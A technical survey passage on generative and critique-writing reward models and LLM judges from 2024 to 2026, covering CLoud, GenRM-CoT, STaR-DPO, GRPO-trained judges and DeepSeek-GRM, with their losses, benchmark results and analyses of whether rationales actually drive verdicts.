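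Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the reward model write its own critiques. Their model, CLoud, is a language model with two output layers, or heads. The language head writes text, and the reward head outputs a number. Given a prompt x and a response y, it works in two steps:

1. The language head writes a critique v of the response.
2. The reward head reads all three texts and outputs the score r(x, y, v).

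An ordinary reward model computes r(x, y) in a single pass, so any reasoning has to take place in its internal activations.

Training starts from preference pairs in which each response comes with a critique from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The reward model first learns to imitate these critiques. It then writes new critiques of the same responses, and these replace the larger model's critiques in the training data. Finally, both heads train together on the new data. With + for the chosen response and − for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

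−log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺, v⁺) − r(x, y⁻, v⁻)) + λ · [−log p(v⁺ | x, y⁺) − log p(v⁻ | x, y⁻)]

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the critiques added to the input. The second part, weighted by λ, keeps the model able to write critiques. Neither part rewards a critique for being true or for leading to the right score, because the first treats the critiques as fixed text and the second only trains the model to reproduce critiques it has already written.

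Ankner and colleagues built CLoud models on Llama-3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, CLoud raised average accuracy by 4.65 points for the smaller model and 5.84 for the larger. The gains were smaller when the models picked the best of 16 responses to each of 500 difficult user requests. CLoud's picks beat a stronger model's responses more often than the ordinary reward models' picks did, by 1.84 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger. Llama-3.1-405B judged these comparisons and had also supplied the preference labels and original critiques for training, so this test is not fully independent of the training.

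When Ankner and colleagues trained the reward head on the original critiques from a 405-billion-parameter model instead of replacing them, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller reward model and 3.03 for the larger. The smaller model lost more than it had gained from using critiques. Its reward head had trained on those original critiques, but in use it received critiques from an 8-billion-parameter model.

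They also tried writing up to 16 critiques of each response and averaging the scores. This helped only in RewardBench's reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points. Even there, the benefit was consistent only for responses of one or two sentences. For longer responses, accuracy began to fall after eight critiques.

### What the reward head can ignore

CLoud's reward head takes both the response and the critique as input, so its score need not depend on the critique. In the pens example, it could score the two answers on their layout, regardless of the critique's comments on the arithmetic. An ordinary reward model is a special case of CLoud in which r(x, y, v) is the same for every critique v, and the loss does not rule this out.

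The experiment with the larger model's critiques suggests that the reward head makes some use of the critiques. If it ignored them, changing their source should have mattered much less. But that head was trained on good critiques. Training on the model's own, weaker critiques may raise accuracy partly by training the head to give them less weight. A direct test would keep the response fixed, change the critique and check whether the score changes, as later researchers did with other judges.

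Hiding the response from the reward head would force it to rely on the critique. But the score would then miss every flaw the critique left out, and the detection-critique gap suggests there can be many. Giving the head access to the response protects accuracy but removes any guarantee that the critique explains the score. Other reward models of 2024 had no separate head and took the verdict from the probability of a generated token.

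CLoud's gains may come partly from extra training rather than from reasoning itself. The ordinary reward models had learned only from preferences, whereas CLoud had also learned from critiques written by a far larger model.

### A later check with thinking switched on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, September 2025) made a cleaner comparison. It used Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models can answer directly or write out their thinking first, so the same model could serve as both kinds of judge. Each judged the RewardBench pairs in both orders, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with a plain average of the four categories in the last column.

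| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, direct | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| 0.6B, thinking | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| 1.7B, direct | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| 4B, direct | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| 4B, thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

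Thinking added about 10 points on average at every model size. Jayarao and colleagues say the gap is largest for Chat Hard, but in their figures it is larger for Reasoning in all three models. The smallest model scored below 50 per cent on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking on, so writing out reasons did not make up for its lack of ability.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking took 1.8 times the computation of answering directly. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points. A reference answer from a stronger model, the remedy that had worked best for Zheng and colleagues, raised the Reasoning score from 77.1 to 85.7 per cent, well short of the 96.1 per cent with thinking.

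Safety was the exception. With a rubric, a written list of what to look for, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 95.3 per cent without thinking. The rubric also beat thinking for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, though not for the smallest. Jayarao and colleagues think this is because judging safety means applying a specific policy, which the rubric spells out.

They also tested the largest of the three models with distractions, such as a false claim that most people preferred one of the answers. Its verdict stayed the same about 91 per cent of the time with thinking and 85 per cent without. But when a sentence in the prompt attributed an answer to a named system or a human expert, the model was slightly less consistent on Chat Hard with thinking than without.

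These results support the claim that judges give better verdicts when they reason first, at least for small models. They don't show whether the reasons were sound. Stronger judges may also gain less. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to give a verdict without explanation and found that most became less consistent, but on hard pairs a few of the strongest models stayed as consistent or became slightly more so.

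The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual cases and found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check the work. It made little difference on short factual questions, and it sometimes worsened the verdict by introducing irrelevant considerations.

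## Reward as next-token prediction, from 2024

CLoud added a second output layer to a language model to produce a score. In August 2024, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues showed in *Generative Verifiers* that the extra layer was unnecessary. Their reward model, GenRM, answers a yes-or-no question about a solution, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes".

### The probability of "Yes"

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. GenRM reads a problem x, a solution y and the question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its reward is

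r(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, I)

Training uses the ordinary language-modelling loss, the negative log-probability of the target token. The target is "Yes" for a correct solution and "No" for an incorrect one. If the model puts 0.9 on "Yes" and 0.1 on "No", the loss is 0.11 for a correct solution and 2.3 for an incorrect one.

A language model gives each token a number z, called a logit, and makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z). When "Yes" and "No" share nearly all the probability, P("Yes") equals sigmoid(z_Yes − z_No), and the loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a verifier to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. The difference is that the score comes from the model's existing output layer, so the model can still write text.

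Zhang and colleagues used this to train one model to verify solutions and to write them:

loss = loss on verification data + λ · loss on correct solutions

They set λ to 1/4 for the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and 1/3 for two word-manipulation tasks. Training the model to write correct solutions made it a better verifier on every task, although too much of this training made verification worse. Training it to verify also improved the solutions it wrote.

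### Averaging over rationales

In the chain-of-thought version, GenRM-CoT, the model writes a rationale v before it reaches the question:

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, v, I), with v sampled from the model

The loss counts every token of the rationale as well as the final "Yes" or "No", so training mostly teaches the model to imitate the text of rationales.

In one of the paper's examples, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for Netflix, plus $10 each for Hulu and Disney Plus, with 20 per cent off for taking both. The solution being graded leaves out the word "each" and counts $8 for the pair instead of $16. A discriminative verifier, which outputs only a number, gave this solution a score above 0.99. GenRM-CoT wrote that the pair should cost $16 and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

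That score is an average. A single rationale may contain mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues sampled K of them and took the mean:

r(x, y) = (1/K) · [P("Yes" | x, y, v₁, I) + … + P("Yes" | x, y, v_K, I)]

If four rationales lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the reward is their average, 0.65. The paper calls this majority voting, but a strict vote would give 0.75, because three of the four rationales favour "Yes".

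The mean estimates the model's overall probability of "Yes" across all the rationales it might write. In *Constitutional AI*, a single rationale had distorted this probability. The standard error is about 0.16 with these four values, and would be about 0.05 with the 32 rationales that Zhang and colleagues normally used, if the spread were the same.

Averaging makes the score more reliable but harder to explain. No single rationale of the four explains a reward of 0.65, and one leads to the opposite verdict. A developer who wants to know why a solution won would have to read all 32 rationales and see where they disagree.

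Like CLoud's reward head, the model has access to the solution when it gives its verdict, so it could ignore the rationale. Training makes this less likely, because the verdicts in the training data agree with the rationales before them, and the easiest way to predict the last token is to use the rationale's conclusion. This only makes the verdict more likely to follow the conclusion, though, and the model may have reached that conclusion first and then written steps to fit it.

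### How the training rationales were made

For the two word tasks, joining the last letters of several words and sorting words alphabetically, a program wrote rationales that were correct by construction. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model, in four steps:

1. Gemini wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems, and a program checked the final answers. The training set took at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem.
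2. Gemini graded each solution step by step while looking at a reference solution, meaning another solution that had reached the right answer.
3. A filter kept only rationales whose verdict matched the answer check. It also dropped every rationale for a solution unless more than half of them agreed with the check, since the program sometimes rejected right answers and some right answers came from wrong reasoning.
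4. GenRM-CoT trained on what remained, without seeing the reference solutions.

The reference solutions were needed because filtering rationales by their verdict still lets unsound ones through. Suppose a model writes 100 rationales without a reference. Forty are sound and end in the right verdict, and the other 60 are unsound and end in a guess. If half of those guesses are right, 70 rationales pass the filter, and 30 of those 70, or 43 per cent, are unsound.

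A reference solution helps the model find real mistakes, but it also weakens the filter, because the model can get the verdict right just by comparing answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 rationales are now sound and 19 of the other 20 still reach the right verdict. The filter then removes only one rationale, and 19 per cent of those that survive are unsound. Any filter that checks only verdicts has this weakness.

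The trained verifier produced rationales of this kind. In one problem, John is 28 and was twice Jim's age 20 years ago, so Jim was 4 then and is 24 now. The solution wrongly sets 2x − 20 equal to 28, finds that Jim was 24 then, and adds 20 to get 44. GenRM-CoT correctly rejects the solution, but it marks the faulty equation as correct and identifies the final addition as the error, even though that addition follows from the previous step.

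Another rationale fails on grounding. A solution adds 4 hours, 2 hours and 1.5 hours to get 7.5 hours. GenRM-CoT calls this step incorrect, saying that the 90 minutes should first be converted to 1.5 hours, but the solution had already done that, and GenRM-CoT gets the same sum. The solution's next step is wrong, so the verdict is again correct.

*Process Reward Models That Think* tests how training on unsound rationales affects a verifier. One training set kept only the 65,000 rationales that judged every step correctly. The other kept all 128,000 that reached the correct final verdict, which is the only thing GenRM checks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the larger set was substantially worse at guiding a search through partial solutions than one trained on the smaller set. Unsound rationales therefore seem to harm the verdicts too, at least when the verifier has to judge individual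 steps.

Some later methods don't use an answer key. *ScalePRM* (2025) generates 16 verifications of each solution and uses the agreement among them to choose one for training. Verifications can agree on the verdict by luck, just as a verdict can match the right answer by luck, but the method can also require agreement on individual steps, which is less likely to happen by chance.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of outcome-only training. It argues that rewarding only the verdict can select for better checking of steps, provided that getting the verdict right depends on knowing which steps are valid. But a model that can guess the verdict, or recognise a wrong answer on sight, doesn't need to check the steps.

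### The comparisons of 2024

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested verifiers by best-of-N. On the word tasks, selecting answers with GenRM-CoT raised the share of problems solved from 5 to 45.3 per cent. On GSM8K, a 9-billion-parameter verifier raised it from 73 to 93.4 per cent by choosing among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. The same verifier, trained only on school problems, raised it from 28 to 44.6 per cent on MATH500's competition problems.

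These gains are relative to taking a single solution, so they include the improvement any competent verifier would bring. The mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, allow a fairer comparison. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Subject | Single solution | Discriminative verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
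| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

In abstract algebra, the discriminative verifier accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points. The generative verifier adds the other 3.5, but its advantage shrinks to half a point on the easiest subject. The advantage looks larger when measured by the number of solutions needed. On MATH500, GenRM-CoT matched the discriminative verifier's 32-solution performance with only about 5 solutions.

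GenRM-CoT also beat two other kinds of verifier. One was a language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, which scored each solution by the probability it gave that solution. The other was Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to reason and given 32 votes. Gemini did worse than the trained verifiers even though they were built on less capable models.

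GenRM without rationales only matched the discriminative verifier or did slightly better, so the "Yes" format by itself added little, and most of the improvement came with the rationales. This doesn't quite show that reasoning at the time of use caused the improvement, because GenRM-CoT had also trained on text explaining where each wrong solution went wrong, while the other two versions had only a label. Training a verifier on rationales, then comparing its scores with and without writing one, could separate these effects.

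Two further results suggest that both effects are real. A verifier trained on rationales that Gemini wrote without a reference solution was clearly worse, so the content of the training text matters. For a fixed verifier, averaging over two or more rationales worked better than using one, so the text the verifier writes when it is used matters too. Accuracy also rose as the verifier grew from 2 to 9 billion parameters.

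All the models in these experiments are now old, and GSM8K left little room for improvement even then. Combining GenRM-CoT's scores with a vote among the solutions raised its GSM8K result only from 93.4 to 93.5 per cent.

### More solutions or more checking

Writing 32 rationales for every solution takes a lot of computation. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked whether it would be better to use that computation to generate more solutions. Two of them, Bansal and Hosseini, had also worked on *Generative Verifiers*. They considered self-consistency as the alternative, in which the model solves the problem many times and the most common answer is chosen, without a verifier.

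If S is the number of solutions, V the number of rationales per solution, and ρ the length of a rationale relative to a solution, then

cost = S · (1 + ρV)

For the trained verifier, ρ was 2. Generating a solution and checking it with 32 rationales therefore takes 65 times as much compute as generating the solution alone. The compute used for 4 checked solutions could instead produce 260 unchecked solutions and a vote among them.

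The verifier looked efficient when compared by number of solutions, matching voting with a quarter as many. But with equal compute, voting was better until the budget became large. The table shows how much more compute generative verification needed to match voting and to reach a given gain over voting's best result.

| Model and test | To match voting | Gain over voting | To reach that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
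| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The tests on MATH used 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8 per cent is about five problems. The verifier was more useful on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, it improved on voting by up to 30 per cent in relative terms. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the score of Llama-3.1-8B, at 256 times the computation. This makes sense, because voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, which happens more often on hard problems.

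Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing budget. The best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of rationales per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each. Solutions take priority because a verifier can't choose a right answer that the model never produced.

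The trade-off is different when the verifier uses less compute. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and combined its scores with a vote. One version, called weighted self-consistency, gives each answer the total score of the solutions that reach it. In the pens example, suppose three solutions give £33 and score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, while two give £31 and score 0.9 and 0.8. A plain vote picks £33, but the weighted vote picks £31, by 1.7 to 0.8.

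With 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, a plain vote got 66.6 per cent right, the verifier alone 60.8, and the best method combining the two 69.1. The verifier was therefore useful only as a correction to the vote. The exam has 30 problems, so the gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem, but similar gains appeared on the 2024 exam and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The difference in computing time is much larger. Generating the 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds on one processor. The discriminative verifier scored them in 1.66 seconds, while a generative verifier called Heimdall, which wrote two rationales for each solution, took 3,424 seconds. With equal computing time, the combined method beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 per cent. Heimdall did better only when allowed more than about 22 minutes per problem.

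Part of that gap comes from model size rather than from writing rationales. Heimdall has 32 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the discriminative verifier, so it would use far more compute even if it wrote nothing. Montgomery and colleagues compare two practical systems, so their figures can't isolate the compute spent on a rationale.

Both papers also study problems with short answers that a program can match, the setting that suits voting best. Nobody can take a majority vote among 32 essays or 32 proofs. Training a policy also requires a score for each of its responses, so the number of model runs needed for checking grows quickly. With N questions, k solutions to each and m checks of each solution, *FABSVer* (2026) puts the total at N · k · (1 + m) runs. For 1,000 questions, 8 solutions and 4 checks, that is 40,000 runs, compared with 8,000 without checks. To avoid the extra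 runs, the paper has the policy write a solution and check it in the same run. This makes the check less independent, since a model that has misread a question will probably misread it again when it checks its own work.

A large model can use fewer tokens checking a small model's solutions than solving the problems itself. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o either solved 181 mathematics problems or judged solutions from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The results were equally good, but GPT-4o used 483 tokens per problem when solving and 193 when judging. Checking would therefore save money for someone who pays for GPT-4o by the token and runs the small model on their own hardware.

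How a verifier uses its token budget also matters. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares averaging up to 64 judgments with a method that proposes specific errors in a solution and then checks whether each one is real. The second method caught at least as many wrong solutions at every budget, and usually more, when both methods used about the same number of tokens and had the same limit on how many correct solutions they could reject. This is encouraging for the use of rationales, because the gain comes from checking their claims instead of only counting their verdicts. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) saves money by using a cheap, unreliable reward model to decide which solutions should get an expensive check and when to generate more.

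None of these calculations includes the compute used to build the verifier. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues that it should be counted before anyone recommends moving a budget from solving to checking. Singhi and colleagues' trained verifier, for example, learned from rationales that GPT-4o wrote, and the formula leaves out the compute used to generate them. This omission matters little for a verifier that will score millions of solutions, but it could change which allocation is better when the verifier is built for a single project.

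### A reward from one token, without a rationale

The generative reward model that needs the least compute writes no reasoning. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on exam questions from subjects such as medicine, law and economics, using a reward model that outputs a single token. The model reads the question, an expert-written reference answer and the last step of the policy's response, and judges whether the two answers match. The reward can be binary (1 for a match and 0 otherwise) or soft (the probability the model assigns to a match).

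The reward model had 7 billion parameters and learned from 160,000 judgments by a 72-billion-parameter model. Policies trained on its rewards did much better than policies trained on rewards from simple text-matching rules. With 100,000 training questions and binary rewards, they answered 35.0 per cent of the multi-subject questions correctly, compared with 16.9 per cent for the policies trained with the rules.

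The case for using the model's confidence is weaker. With one training algorithm, REINFORCE, soft rewards gave 31.2 per cent on the multi-subject questions and binary rewards gave 27.3. The difference was 1.9 points with a second algorithm, and with a third, soft rewards gave 29.0 and binary rewards 29.1. In mathematics, both did about equally well throughout. Su and colleagues think the model is almost always certain there because it is easy to see whether two mathematical answers match. They think soft rewards help when the match is debatable.

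Writing a rationale first can destroy information about the model's uncertainty, as Bai and colleagues had found, so GenRM-CoT has to average many rationales to measure it. Without a rationale, the probability of a single token indicates uncertainty with very little computation, although that probability may not be accurate.

The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the reward model also graded the final tests, so the policies were partly trained to score well with that grader. Its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes this less worrying.

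These results are consistent with the benefit of rationales in *Generative Verifiers*, because the two reward models have different tasks. GenRM has to judge whether a solution is right, and without a rationale it was hardly better than a discriminative verifier. The reward model of Su and colleagues is given the right answer and only has to recognise it in other words. Su and colleagues leave open whether rationales would help with this simpler task too. Their model also isn't shown the steps that led to the answer, so a policy earns full reward for a correct conclusion regardless of how it got there.

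## Ranking chains of thought, from preference pairs to reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

GenRM-CoT learned to write rationales by imitating ones that ended in the right verdict. Its training did not use the rationales with wrong verdicts, although pairing a failure with a success on the same case can show a model what to avoid. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly trained reward models on such pairs.

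"Ranking chains of thought" can mean two things. A reward model can rank a policy's solution traces so that the system keeps the best one. Or developers can rank the rationales that a reward model has written about one case and train it to write more like the better ones, which changes how it reasons.

### Ordering candidate solutions

*Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* ranks solution traces with EORM, a reward model that takes a question and a trace and outputs one number, the energy E, where lower is better. In theory, each trace y has a probability proportional to exp(−E(y)). Computing that probability would require summing over every possible trace, which is infeasible. But the sum is the same for all candidates, so the system can ignore it and pick the trace with the lowest energy.

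Five language models wrote the training solutions, 256 for each problem in the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and each solution has a label for whether its final answer is correct. The loss for a problem is the average, over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, of

log(1 + exp(E(correct) − E(incorrect)))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score r replaced by −E, so "energy" is mostly a change of sign. If 60 of the 256 solutions are correct, pairing each with the 196 incorrect ones gives 60 × 196 = 11,760 pairs without any human comparisons.

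When a model is trained to compare solutions to the same problem, its loss depends only on the differences between their energies, so learning which problems are hard doesn't lower it. This is an advantage over a verifier that labels each solution separately, like that of Cobbe and colleagues, which can lower its loss by learning which problems are hard, even though this doesn't help it choose between two solutions to one problem.

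Choosing among 256 solutions from Llama 3 8B, EORM scored 90.7 per cent on GSM8K and 63.7 on MATH. The paper lists Llama 3 itself at 76.6 and 28.9. Its main comparison covers other models of similar size but not a majority vote over the same 256 solutions, so it's hard to tell how much the ranking adds. On four exams outside the training data, with 64 solutions per question, EORM averaged 49.9 per cent with Llama 3, while TTRL, which trains the language model on its own majority votes, averaged 46.5. With Qwen 2.5 7B, EORM averaged 74.3 and TTRL 73.5.

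The paper also claims that EORM implicitly favours coherent reasoning. This is doubtful because its labels, like those of Cobbe and colleagues, mark flawed solutions as correct if the answer is right. EORM also produces no rationale for its ranking that could be checked.

### Training a judge on its own successes and failures

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, October 2024) applied ranking to rationales. Its model was also called GenRM, the name Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had used two months earlier. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read a prompt and two responses, then wrote several rationales, each ending with a choice. The preference data then showed which rationales had reached the right choice.

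They tried using the results in two ways. STaR-SFT fine-tuned the judge only on rationales that reached the right verdict. STaR-DPO paired a rationale that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict, and trained the judge on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO follows from the formula for the best possible policy, which gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/τ). Solving for the reward gives

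r = τ · log(π / π_ref) + a constant

A model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels, so training needs no separate reward model. Papers on DPO usually write β for τ. If q is the prompt with its two responses, o⁺ a rationale with the right verdict and o⁻ a rationale with the wrong one, the loss is

−log sigmoid(β · log[π(o⁺ | q) / π_ref(o⁺ | q)] − β · log[π(o⁻ | q) / π_ref(o⁻ | q)])

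At the start of training π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, making o⁺ ten times as likely and o⁻ a tenth as likely reduces the loss to 0.49. A 200-token rationale becomes ten times as likely if each token becomes only about 1.2 per cent more likely on average. The loss does not identify which sentence in the rationale led to the right verdict.

Mahan and colleagues first trained their judges on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 comparisons of answers to general requests. Every generative judge voted 32 times on each comparison. On held-out comparisons from the same data, STaR-DPO was right 73.9 per cent of the time, about the same as ordinary reward models. On RewardBench, which was not part of its training data, STaR-DPO scored 81.9 per cent, compared with 77.8 for the untrained judge and 78.9 for a judge trained to answer without reasoning.

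The difference was larger after training on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. On held-out data, STaR-DPO reached 90.2 per cent and the ordinary reward models about 94. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, STaR-DPO scored 87.2 per cent and the judge trained without reasoning 70.8, while the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. Training with reasoning therefore helped little on familiar data but generalised much better to new data. On the other RewardBench categories, STaR-DPO scored 75.0 per cent against the untrained judge's 78.0, so some performance was still lost.

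STaR-SFT barely changed the judge, which scored 67.75 per cent on UltraFeedback before training and 67.4 per cent after. This makes sense because the judge could already write the rationales it was imitating. It seems to have learned mostly from the failures.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Assistant A answers "Dolphin and shark", and Assistant B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge prefers B for its detail. The judge trained with STaR-DPO also makes the irrelevant criticism that A lacks depth, but it gives more weight to the user's request for two species and picks A.

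### Rationales written from the answer

Mahan and colleagues also told a model which response had won and asked it to write a rationale for that choice. A judge fine-tuned on these rationales matched STaR-DPO on held-out data from both training sets but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench.

They suspect that the rationales differed too much from what the judge would write itself, and another of their experiments supports this. Training only on GPT-4's rationales gave 62.6 per cent on UltraFeedback and 70.5 on RewardBench, both below the untrained judge's scores. When GPT-4 supplied rationales only for the first round and the judge then trained on its own, the scores rose to 71.7 and 78.3.

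A second reason may be that a model told which response won can write a persuasive case for it without including anything that would help a reader work out the winner. A judge trained to imitate such texts learns to defend verdicts, but has to reach them using other features of the responses. That could work on familiar data and fail elsewhere, which is the pattern they found.

### Pairs with a built-in loser

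*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) did without human preference labels. A language model answered a user's request, then wrote a similar request and a good answer to it. The two answers formed a preference pair for the original request, with the second as the worse response. For example, the price of 12 pencils would be the worse response to "What do 12 pens cost?"

For each pair, the judge wrote 15 rationales, and the developers kept one that reached the right verdict. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these, without using the rationales that reached the wrong verdict, and had the improved judge write the next round of rationales. After five rounds, the judge's RewardBench score had risen from 75.4 to 88.3 per cent. The same model trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples scored 85.6 per cent.

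Accuracy rose from 58.9 to 84.2 per cent on Chat Hard but only from 78.5 to 81.0 on Reasoning, even though all the training requests came from a category labelled reasoning. Training on the human-labelled data gave 86.7 on Reasoning. The way the pairs were built probably explains the small gain on Reasoning, because a judge can reject an answer to the wrong question without finding a faulty step. On MT-Bench, agreement with human judgments rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 per cent.

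It's unclear why imitating successes worked so well here and so poorly for Mahan and colleagues. The judge here was almost nine times as large, and the data were different.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Both methods collect a batch of rationales, train on it, and repeat this a few times at most. In 2025, several groups turned to reinforcement learning, in which the reward model keeps generating new rationales as it improves. The reward model is itself trained as the policy, and a simple rule rewards it when its verdict matches the label.

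The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in 2024. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, give a plain account of it. The judge writes a group of rationales about the same case, and each gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token in a rationale gets that rationale's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from the starting model.

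Suppose six of eight rationales reach the right verdict. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each of the six gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each of the other two gets −1.73. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages, because the scale cancels out.

| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
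|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

This calculation doesn't use the content of the rationale, so GRPO on verdicts ranks each rationale only by its verdict. In the pens example, suppose three of the six successful rationales identify the error in 12 × 3, two praise Answer A's layout, and one includes the false claim that Answer B left out the discount. All six get +0.58. If one of the two failed rationales correctly calculates 12 × 3 as 36 but then names the wrong answer by mistake, the whole rationale gets −1.73, including the correct arithmetic.

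A lucky guess can get the strongest reinforcement. If seven of eight rationales reach the wrong verdict and the eighth reaches the right one for a bad reason, every token of the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65.

Over many cases, training still favours better reasons to some extent. Suppose a judge checks the arithmetic in half of its rationales and is right 95 per cent of the time, while in the other half it judges by layout and is right 60 per cent of the time. The average advantage is then about +0.42 for checking and −0.42 for layout, so checking becomes more common. This effect disappears if layout predicts the label as well as checking does. It also disappears if the judge's verdict is fixed before it starts to write, because any rationale then gets the same reward. Later measurements found that rationales got worse under outcome-only training.

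### Four reward models of 2025

DeepSeek's own reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, came out in April. It writes principles for each case, then criticises the responses and gives each a score from 1 to 10 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). In *Constitutional AI*, by contrast, people wrote the principles that guided the feedback model.

A preliminary test motivated the training. GPT-4o scored 76.1 per cent on Chat Hard without principles, 75.9 with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8 with only those principles that had led to correct scores. Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 under the same three conditions. Because the filter used the correct answers, the gains from filtering overstate what a judge could gain without them.

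Liu and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-GRM on sampled rationales that had scored the responses correctly, leaving out cases that were too easy. Some of the rationales came from prompts that revealed the best response, and they noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. They saw this as a reason to use reinforcement learning, in which the model gets no such hint. With GRPO, the model received a reward of +1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise.

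At inference time, the model can judge the same responses many times and add up the scores. If three rounds give Answer A 7, 8 and 6 and Answer B 7, 6 and 7, A wins by 21 to 20, although the first round was a tie. Each round may use different principles, and some rounds may be poor, so Liu and colleagues trained a meta reward model to predict whether each round's principles and critique are correct. The training data label outcomes, not critiques, so "correct" presumably means that the scores were right.

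*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM at 88.5 per cent on RewardBench. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a CLoud model of the same size scored 82.0 and a Bradley-Terry model 81.7. CLoud's developers had found a much larger advantage in their own tests. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 76.8 for a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM.

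*RM-R1* (2025) trains a model first to imitate high-quality reasoning from other models, then by reinforcement learning based on whether its verdicts match the labels. The model sorts each request by type and writes rubrics for judging the responses. According to the paper, removing the sorting, the imitation or the reinforcement learning makes the model worse. In the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the better of two 7-billion-parameter versions scored 82.3 per cent on RewardBench and averaged 70.1 over five benchmarks.

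The RM-R1 paper also says that the model learns to "faithfully follow its own criteria". This claim is based on reading examples, which can show that a verdict agrees with the rubric but not that the verdict depended on the rubric.

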